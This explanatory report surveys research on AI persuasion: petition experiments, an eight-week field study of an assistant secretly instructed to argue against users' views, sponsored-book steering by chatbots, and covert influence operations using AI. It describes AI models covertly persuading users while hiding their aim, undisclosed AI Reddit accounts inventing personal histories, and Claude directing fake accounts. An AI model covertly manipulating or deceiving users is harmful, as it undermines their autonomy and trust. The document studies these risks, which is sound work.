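Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to take a more political action, signing a real petition. They ran two experiments in Britain, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign, without revealing this aim, a petition on a subject such as electoral reform, facial recognition or child poverty. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form.

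The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. When they could redirect money to a different charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original one.

Akbulut and colleagues, whose control group read one-sided cards, found a more mixed pattern. Talking to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy made people more willing to sign a petition than reading the cards did, but it did not clearly raise donations. Conversations about investment made people more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, while those about health supplements had no clear effect on either action measured. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made no detectable difference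 to petition signing. The petition was also a weaker test of action, because participants only had to say they were willing to sign, anonymously.

### Why opinions are a poor guide to actions

The petition experiments also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most got the most signatures. The first experiment compared the effects of 15 combinations of model and prompt on support for the petition with their effects on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose in perfect step. In the second experiment, across eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

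This matters because most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions. If a developer tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that shifts opinions less, believing it to be safer, that version could still be more effective at getting people to act.

In the second experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. Letting the model mix all the strategies added the most, at 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy worked fairly well, so the choice of technique mattered less for signing than for opinions.

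The near-zero correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so someone who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. With only eight strategies to compare, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 or higher to stand out from chance, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. The fact-heavy prompt provides firmer evidence, because it was better at changing opinions than the other prompts but produced no more signatures in either experiment.

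### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense. Someone who already favours electoral reform needs little persuading, yet may never have signed anything. A conversation can supply the request, the link and a reason to sign now.

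Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's views, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. A campaign needs facts and arguments to win over opponents, but it can gain from AI without changing anyone's mind if supporters who would have stayed at home turn out to vote. An opinion poll could miss that effect entirely. However, no one in these experiments had to vote, and signing a petition takes only a minute or two. The experiments did not test whether AI can mobilise people to do something more demanding.

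### Choosing a product

Chatbots can also influence what people choose when they consult them while shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what would be expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the share was slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one.

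Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to that chatbot noticed any bias. When instructed to hide its aim, the chatbot was less effective (40.7%), but only 14.6% of people noticed the bias. People did not seem to regret their choices much, since they were about as likely as the search-engine group to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Many participants presumably had no strong preference between unfamiliar books, which would make their choices easier to change than a vote.

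### Paid attention

Participants in the contests and the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, which guaranteed an attentive audience. A campaign would have to find people willing to spend ten minutes arguing with its chatbot. The petition researchers suggest that getting this attention may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

Linch goes further and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasive ability, mainly because its visible influence on the world seems smaller than the experiments would predict. His definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in the experiments and includes mass communication and building relationships, so he can accept that AI won the contests and still doubt that it is the better persuader overall. AI's influence could also be small because it has limited access to people,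 rather than because it lacks skill. But access alone may not be enough. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, an assistant that worked persuasion into people's ordinary use of AI had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

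## Do these effects appear in ordinary life?

AI persuades people in ordinary use, but much less than in survey experiments. When researchers gave people a chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their views on one policy, those views moved about a tenth as far as they did after a single openly persuasive conversation. Most people seldom talk to a chatbot about politics, and those who do mainly want facts, so AI has few chances to persuade them. It has many more in the last days before an election.

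### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a political conversation has begun, but not how often people would have such conversations outside the experiment. The political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They imitated a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions to shift users' opinions.

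In the summer of 2026, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers had built an AI assistant that resembled ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Before the main experiment, participants spent about four weeks getting used to the assistant, and the researchers paid them to complete tasks with it, such as planning a trip.

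The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (the stealth group);
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant (the control group);
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

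Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because it should have been an easy subject for covert persuasion. Many Americans have no firm opinion about it, and politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it, too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied the policy as a response to jobs lost to AI.

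The hidden instruction told the assistant to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fit the subject. The assistant gave supporters of the policy arguments against it and gave opponents arguments for it. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and the researchers paid them $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

### A tenth of the effect

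At the end, 2,566 participants answered three questions about basic income. The researchers measured the covert effect by comparing the stealth group with everyone who had used the ordinary assistant. They measured the overt effect by comparing people who had just had the openly persuasive conversation with control participants who had instead chatted about autumn.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
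|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support, counted as a vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Allowing for chance, the true shift in attitudes could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the true shift in support anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The researchers also asked one of the three questions every week during the experiment, and the stealth group did not clearly differ from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys.

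The overt conversation had a large effect on the same kind of people, with the same subject and questions. The small covert effect therefore can't be due to unusually stubborn participants or to opinions on basic income being hard to change.

### Few openings and a weak message

Most conversations gave the assistant no chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group saw no mention of basic income in the full eight weeks.

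Many other political subjects would have offered fewer chances for these effects to appear. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

But rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and overt effects. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it could change the minds only of people who saw the argument, its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.07 on those people (0.034 ÷ 0.51). Reaching everyone would then have doubled the average effect, but only to a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

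Meeting the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the assistant would get to persuade them. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The most likely reason is that an aside in a conversation about something else is a weak message. It contains few facts, and the user has little reason to raise an objection that the assistant could answer. The effect may also have faded before the final survey, since some people had last seen the argument weeks earlier. Among those with a suitable conversation within the previous day, the estimated effect on people who met the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. That is about two-fifths of the overt effect,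 but these people were not a random sample and may have differed from the rest.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion can work fairly well when people are already discussing the subject, and that secrecy was therefore not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on attitudes to basic income.

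That effect also faded. Three weeks later it was 0.10 standard deviations, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction it was 0.03, which could be due to chance.

### How users reacted

Some people in the stealth group noticed a difference. On average, the group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them. Both differences were between 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. For the overt conversation, these differences were 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations.

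The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case. But they trusted the assistant about as much as others did and sent about as many messages during the experiment.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade more people by having its assistant raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, but that users would then be more likely to notice and leave. To test part of this, they took 437 user messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income and generated a new reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. They scored the original covert replies and the new ones with a reward model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs.

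This evidence is fairly indirect, because no user saw the new replies. The participants' own reactions are more informative, and they were mild. Willingness to continue dropped by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which might not deter a company with a strong reason to influence its users.

### What the experiment may overstate or understate

A company that copied the method exactly would probably have less effect. Opinions on a more divisive issue, or on the candidates in a prominent election, should be harder to change. The weekly payments, the news story and the suggested topics also created more chances to influence people than ordinary use would.

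However, a company could do more than the researchers, who changed only the instruction and kept it restrained to avoid suspicion. It could also train its model to persuade, which worked in the British survey experiments, or steer the model's web searches towards biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, whereas many people have used their regular chatbot for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

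The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and 83% of participants in the main experiment had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states. Politically engaged people tend to hold firmer views, so a less engaged group might have changed their views more.

### How often people ask chatbots about elections

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September 2026. According to its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.51% were about elections or voting. The field experiment found a similar share, with about 0.7% of conversations on its platform concerning the midterms. In Anthropic's sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or about 25.

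Surveys give higher numbers because they count people rather than conversations. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in mid-October said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Someone who asks about an election in one of their 500 conversations in a year counts towards Pew's 8%, but elections make up only 0.2% of that person's conversations.

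*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news article on the survey, reports that use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%). Of those users, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Only 427 respondents had used chatbots for election information, so the percentages for users could be off by nearly six points either way.

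The political scientist Jonathan Nagler found more political use in conversations with Grok and in donated ChatGPT conversations. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that 5% to 18% of the queries in his datasets were political. "Political" covers much more than elections, and Anthropic's broader figure of 5.75% falls within this range. Nagler also found that people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for a judgment about whom to support.

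Some voters do want a chatbot's judgment on how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. The voter had chosen the goal and asked for the advice herself, whereas the assistant in the field experiment had to wait for an opportunity.

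On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 10% touched on politics. Most people still wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote.

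### Why political advertisements change few votes

The covert effect in the field experiment was about as large as a campaign advertisement's. The best-known evidence on advertisements is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

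Coppock and his co-authors found similarly small effects for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and early and late in the campaign. They found little sign that the average was small because large effects cancelled out, as could happen if an advertisement won over one party's voters and repelled the other's.

These experiments show that the effects are small, but they don't fully explain why. A likely reason is that a short advertisement tells voters little that is new about a famous candidate, and most voters already have a party and a settled opinion. Inattention can't be the main reason, because the researchers arranged for people to see the advertisements. A chatbot can supply dozens of claims and respond to a person's own doubts, which may be why it has a larger effect in a similar experiment.

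Velez and colleagues point out that, outside experiments, an advertisement has to reach people, who then have to accept its message. The people most likely to follow politics tend to have the firmest opinions, while those who might be easier to persuade often avoid the subject. Opposing campaigns also respond to each other, so even a successful advertisement may produce little net change.

Face-to-face canvassing, phone calls and letters have not reliably overcome these problems. Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero.

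### How many conversations would move a vote by one point?

Suppose a million people vote on a proposal for a universal basic income, and a campaign wants to raise support by one percentage point, a net gain of 10,000 votes. In the final survey, an openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. If similar conversations before the vote gained 21 votes per 100 voters, the campaign would need about 48,000 of them, each with a different voter. That is 4.8% of voters, and the share (1 ÷ 21) is the same for an electorate of any size.

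This is only an illustration, because it assumes that a paid conversation in a survey works just as well in a real campaign. Some of its other assumptions also make persuasion look easier than it would be:

- **Every effect lasts until the vote.** The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation. If only a third remained a month later, as in the *Nature* study of election chatbots, the shift would be 7 points and the campaign would have to reach about 14% of voters.
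- **The campaign talks only to people it can win over.** The chatbot in the experiment always argued against a person's existing view. If half of a real campaign's conversations were with people already on its side, and these gained it nothing, it would need about twice as many.
- **Answers in a survey match votes.** The researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and a neutral answer as a no. They did not observe anyone voting.
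- **Nobody argues back.** A rival campaign with its own chatbot could cancel some of the gain.

Even the 4.8% would be hard to reach. In the Pew survey, about 3% of adults were asking chatbots for suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If all of them had a full persuasive conversation, in the same direction and with the same effect, the total would move by about 0.7 points. For that to happen, different companies' chatbots would have to favour the same side, or one company would have to have nearly all of these users.

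### The case that fears are overstated

Before most of the experiments on chatbots, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made an influential argument for calm in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before generative AI, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group who actively sought them out did much of the reading. If a campaign uses AI to produce a hundred times as many false articles, people still have no more time to read them.

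They respond similarly to two other common fears. AI can make false content look more convincing, but people who wanted convincing fakes already had the tools to make them. AI can also tailor messages to individuals, but a tailored message still has to reach its target, and tailoring seems to add little persuasive power. The later British experiments supported the point about persuasive power.

By 2026 the evidence that AI could persuade people in conversation was much stronger, and Simon accepted it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. In an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he predicted that AI would not significantly shape election results in the near future and worried more about people slowly losing trust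 in institutions.

The cost of persuasion fits Simon's argument. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. A chatbot's replies cost very little, so the gap should be far wider if they were the main expense. At those prices, 10,000 extra votes would cost $480,000 to $750,000 with AI and $1 million without it, which is a useful saving for a campaign but hardly a new kind of power.

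Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument works best for articles, posts and videos, which compete for people's time. It works less well for a chatbot that people already consult every day, because its maker doesn't have to attract their attention. In the field experiment, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant at least ten times a week, so attention to it was not scarce, but the participants lacked interest in politics. This supports the idea that demand limits persuasion, but it also means that the limit should loosen whenever people become more interested in politics.

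### Close elections, growing use and repeated exposure

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If one percentage point of the vote moves from one side to the other in a two-way contest, the margin changes by two points. Many contests are closer than that, including the 2000 American presidential election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

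The arithmetic is right, but the experiment does not establish that covert persuasion can move a vote by one point, because the true effect on support could easily be zero. Almost any influence can be decisive in a close enough election, including the other side's advertisements, so a narrow result would show only that AI could have changed the outcome.

A stronger reply is that use is growing. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of American adults had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Political use has grown along with the number of users, though probably not much faster. According to Anthropic's figures in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use overall that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The 0.51% in late September 2026 is close to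 the overall figure for 2024, although the two cover somewhat different sets of users and products.

People may also see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. It predicted that a much larger share would see AI-written summaries in Google searches. Reading a summary is different from having a conversation, so the large effects in survey experiments don't show how persuasive these summaries are.

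The main reason not to rely too heavily on the low averages is that they were measured before political use rose. The field experiment ended about five weeks before the midterms, and Anthropic's September figures come from the same period. By Election Day, the share of Claude conversations about elections had risen roughly tenfold, and any persuasion at that point would have had little time to fade. People were also asking for help with judicial races and ballot measures, which many voters know little about. The survey experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced larger shifts than the one on the presidential race.

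In those conversations, the voter raises the subject, which removes the main obstacle in the field experiment. The social media test is probably a better guide to them than the result on basic income, because people were already discussing the subject when the assistant covertly took a side. It produced a shift of 0.17 standard deviations, well above the effect of a passing mention but about half that of the overt conversation about basic income. However, participants discussed social media because the researchers paid them to, and none was about to vote on it. No experiment has yet tested a covertly biased chatbot on people who chose to use it to decide how to vote.

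The evidence on repeated exposure is weaker. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks, but members of the stealth group had an average of only about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and more than half had none. The experiment is therefore good evidence about rare exposure, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if a familiar chatbot made the same case every day.

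## How do covert campaigns use AI to fake people, news outlets and agreement?

Covert campaigns use AI to write as invented journalists, experts and ordinary citizens, and sometimes to make a few operators look like many people. Most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed reached few people. Two campaigns made public in October 2026 went further and got their material into real news outlets. The companies' reports cover how far the material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

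### The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016

Influence operations are much older than generative AI. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media. Researchers later compared what American users could have seen from the agency on Twitter with changes in those users' survey answers. They found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026).

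Exposure to the agency's posts was very uneven. If 10,000 users had seen them 100,000 times in total, the 100 most exposed users would have seen about 700 posts each, and everyone else about three. The most exposed users were disproportionately strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump.

The study covered one platform and could have missed a small effect. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, which questions about candidates would not fully capture. They argue that the operation shows the limits of human labour, which is expensive and slow to adjust, and that AI can overcome those limits. But the agency already had enough content. It mostly failed to reach people who might have changed their minds, and cheaper writing alone does not solve that problem.

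### What AI changes

The clearest change is that operators no longer need staff who write like native speakers. Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They were less careful outside ChatGPT. One Telegram channel in their network posed as an American outlet but promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective".

Platforms have long caught fake accounts by looking for posts with text or timing too similar to be a coincidence. A language model can make the same point in hundreds of different ways, so a campaign doesn't have to reuse the text that gave older networks away.

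To keep a false identity convincing, staff have to spend time posting and remembering what the identity has already said. A more recent possibility is that an AI agent with a stored memory could do this around the clock.

Foreign operatives now have cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the savings apply to only part of the work. The first five influence operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, all mixed AI text with other material (Michigan Public, 2024). Two and a half years later, OpenAI wrote that its latest cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some tasks easier.

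### Output, audience and belief

A campaign's output is what it publishes, and its audience is whoever sees it. Neither reveals how many people came to believe something new.

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed for the Brookings Institution before he joined the company. A score of 1 means the material stayed on one platform and spread no further, and 2 usually means it appeared on several platforms but found no real audience. At 3, real users on several platforms have begun to pick it up. At 4, it reaches the established media, and at 5, prominent people amplify it. A score of 6 means it triggered a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. The scale measures how far material travels, so even a high score does not show that the public believed it.

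None of the first five operations scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). An Israeli firm, Stoic, ran one of them, using fake accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in August 2024 wrote about both sides of the American presidential race, but most of its posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the operation's return after the ban, with accounts posing as residents of the countries it targeted.

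High view counts can also mislead, because they don't show who watched, for how long, or whether they agreed. A Russian operation that used an AI newsreader got about 255,000 views on YouTube across 50 videos, but its main account on X had 172 followers, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

The cases from August and October 2026 are more elaborate. In the table, details of the first come from OpenAI's own account, and details of the others come from Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

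| Campaign | Output | Known audience | Score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | A false think tank, with social media posts promoting it | Few views per post; Telegram channels with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines" articles (Iran) | Almost 100 articles by seven invented writers | Readers of about a dozen outlets; often few comments or reactions | 4 |
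| "Bogus Bylines" comments (Iran) | Batches of social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | A front think tank, forged messages and fake audio | Press coverage and official denials in several countries | 5 |

### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts in Iran that it calls Bogus Bylines. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors. The supposed authors were Western freelance writers, most of them American. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, with more appearing after war broke out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

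Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, follows one column to the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The column carried the name of Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the seven. The publisher received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. He thought it suited his readers and, because he trusted PeaceVoice, did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice had not known who Hoskins was either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. An editor who checked might have found earlier articles and social media profiles that seemed to confirm Hoskins was real.

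The fabricated authors' arguments were not necessarily false. As Mina points out, an article could make a fair criticism of American policy while hiding who had prepared it. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct, but many readers would have read an argument against the war differently if they had known that it came from a covert operation in Iran. Concealing the source is close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe as manipulation.

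OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire and did not name a client. The operation scored 4 because real outlets published the articles, though the articles may have had few readers. Nobody surveyed those readers, so the effect on their beliefs is unknown.

The tactic also predates the technology. In 2019 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described Endless Mayfly, an earlier operation whose invented people had bylines on other organisations' websites. In the newer case, AI probably made the writing more fluent. Bot Mutiny cites Darren Linvill, a media forensics researcher at Clemson University, who credits AI with making the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

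### Two think tanks

The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its most original product was an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. Some were attributed to the wrong person, such as a paper on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, found that some of the listed experts did not know about the institute and that others had died.

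ChatGPT's main part in this was to write promotional posts. The authority came from stolen scholarship, which needed no AI.

Dark Clark, the second operation in OpenAI's October report, went further by recruiting real people. Its Social Research Center employed staff in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group, and they seem to have produced most of its original content. The centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Much of the work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

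In one case, the operators reported sending a forged email in the name of an education authority in Lima that told schools to hold events about Ukraine mentioning Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles hate. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, a fake recording featured a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

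The denial shows that officials took the claim seriously enough to answer it, but not how many people believed it or whether they still believed it afterwards. Accounts from the operators are also unreliable, because the operators were writing for a superior and OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI rated 5, but it is weak evidence that AI-written propaganda is powerful. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Their reach seems to have come from unwitting staff, forged documents and journalists who repeated the stories. Similarly, OpenAI reports that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

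### What company reports miss

AI companies can see evidence that outside investigators rarely can, including the instructions operators typed. Mina describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know he was being impersonated. Investigators could not have learned this from posts on a public website. Anthropic, however, could not see what those people believed afterwards.

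The companies also see only the operations that use their own models and that they catch. They have no record of operators who run freely downloadable models. The exposed cases may therefore be the careless ones, and the low scores may understate what better-hidden campaigns achieve. But a campaign that reached millions of people would be harder to hide from people outside those companies.

Commercial interests may affect which cases receive attention. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans from varied backgrounds and criticised data centres in the United States. OpenAI depends on such data centres. Its finding may well be accurate, but it doesn't imply that opposition to data centres in the United States is mainly foreign or fake.

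Domestic groups can use similar methods. Luke James reported in Tom's Hardware on an automated American news site linked to a political fund associated with OpenAI. Bots posing as journalists interviewed real people for the site, and its coverage overlapped with the interests of a public relations firm's clients. The site published 94 stories, but X users shared them only four times.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

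Researchers at the University of Zurich did measure changes of opinion, using a method that was widely condemned. From late 2024 to early 2025 they ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them.

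The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Some were generic, some used another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics, and some imitated comments that had earned deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate, and that no forum user had said they suspected an AI was writing them.

The result is valuable because it comes from a real forum rather than a paid survey. But the people who post there have asked to be persuaded, and a delta records only what someone says at that moment, so it doesn't show whether they still believe it a month later. The study also used ordinary comments as its comparison, and many of those may have taken little effort. The researchers abandoned publication after the protests, so other scientists have had little chance to examine the data.

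The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and some accounts invented sensitive personal histories, such as those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment before posting it, that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, and that society needed to know how well such manipulation works.

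The invented histories also weaken the experiment scientifically. If a supposed victim changes someone's mind about sexual violence, the cause could be the argument or the false testimony. Researchers can also do such studies with consent, since participants in the eight-week study of a covertly persuasive assistant had agreed to take part.

### What would count as an AI swarm

In an article for *Science*, Schroeder and his 21 co-authors address a larger concern than these cases, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. Their article is a forecast and policy proposal, not an experiment, and they describe the harms as conditional.

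The published cases show some of these properties, though often only because people did the work.

| Property of a swarm | Evidence from real campaigns |
|---|---|
| Keeps persistent identities and memory | Partial: Bogus Bylines used invented writers for over a year, but people managed them |
| Pursues shared goals while varying tone and content | Observed: accounts posing as different kinds of Americans pushed the same cause |
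| Adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond | Partial: an AI has chosen how accounts should react to other users' posts |
| Runs with minimal human oversight | Not shown in these cases |
| Works across platforms | Observed in many campaigns |

The evidence on adaptation comes from a case Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, in which a commercial operation used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. The operation resembled a swarm more than a batch of AI-written comments does, but it fell well short of what Schroeder and colleagues imagine, in which thousands of self-directing agents would run millions of small tests and copy whatever worked.

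### How false agreement could change opinions

Suppose 40 residents discuss a planned data centre on a local forum, with 24 against it and 16 in favour. An operator adds 30 invented residents who support it. A 60% majority against the project now looks like a 66% majority for it (46 of 70). Even if the invented residents say nothing false about the data centre, they mislead readers about how many people support it.

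Agreement is informative only if people reach their views separately. If 100 people estimate a figure and each is typically wrong by 20, in random directions, most of the errors cancel and the average is typically wrong by only about 2 (20 ÷ √100). If one operator supplies half of the estimates and always makes them 10 too high, the 100 estimates come from only 51 independent sources, and the average becomes about 5 too high. Adding more estimates does not remove that error if half of them still come from the operator.

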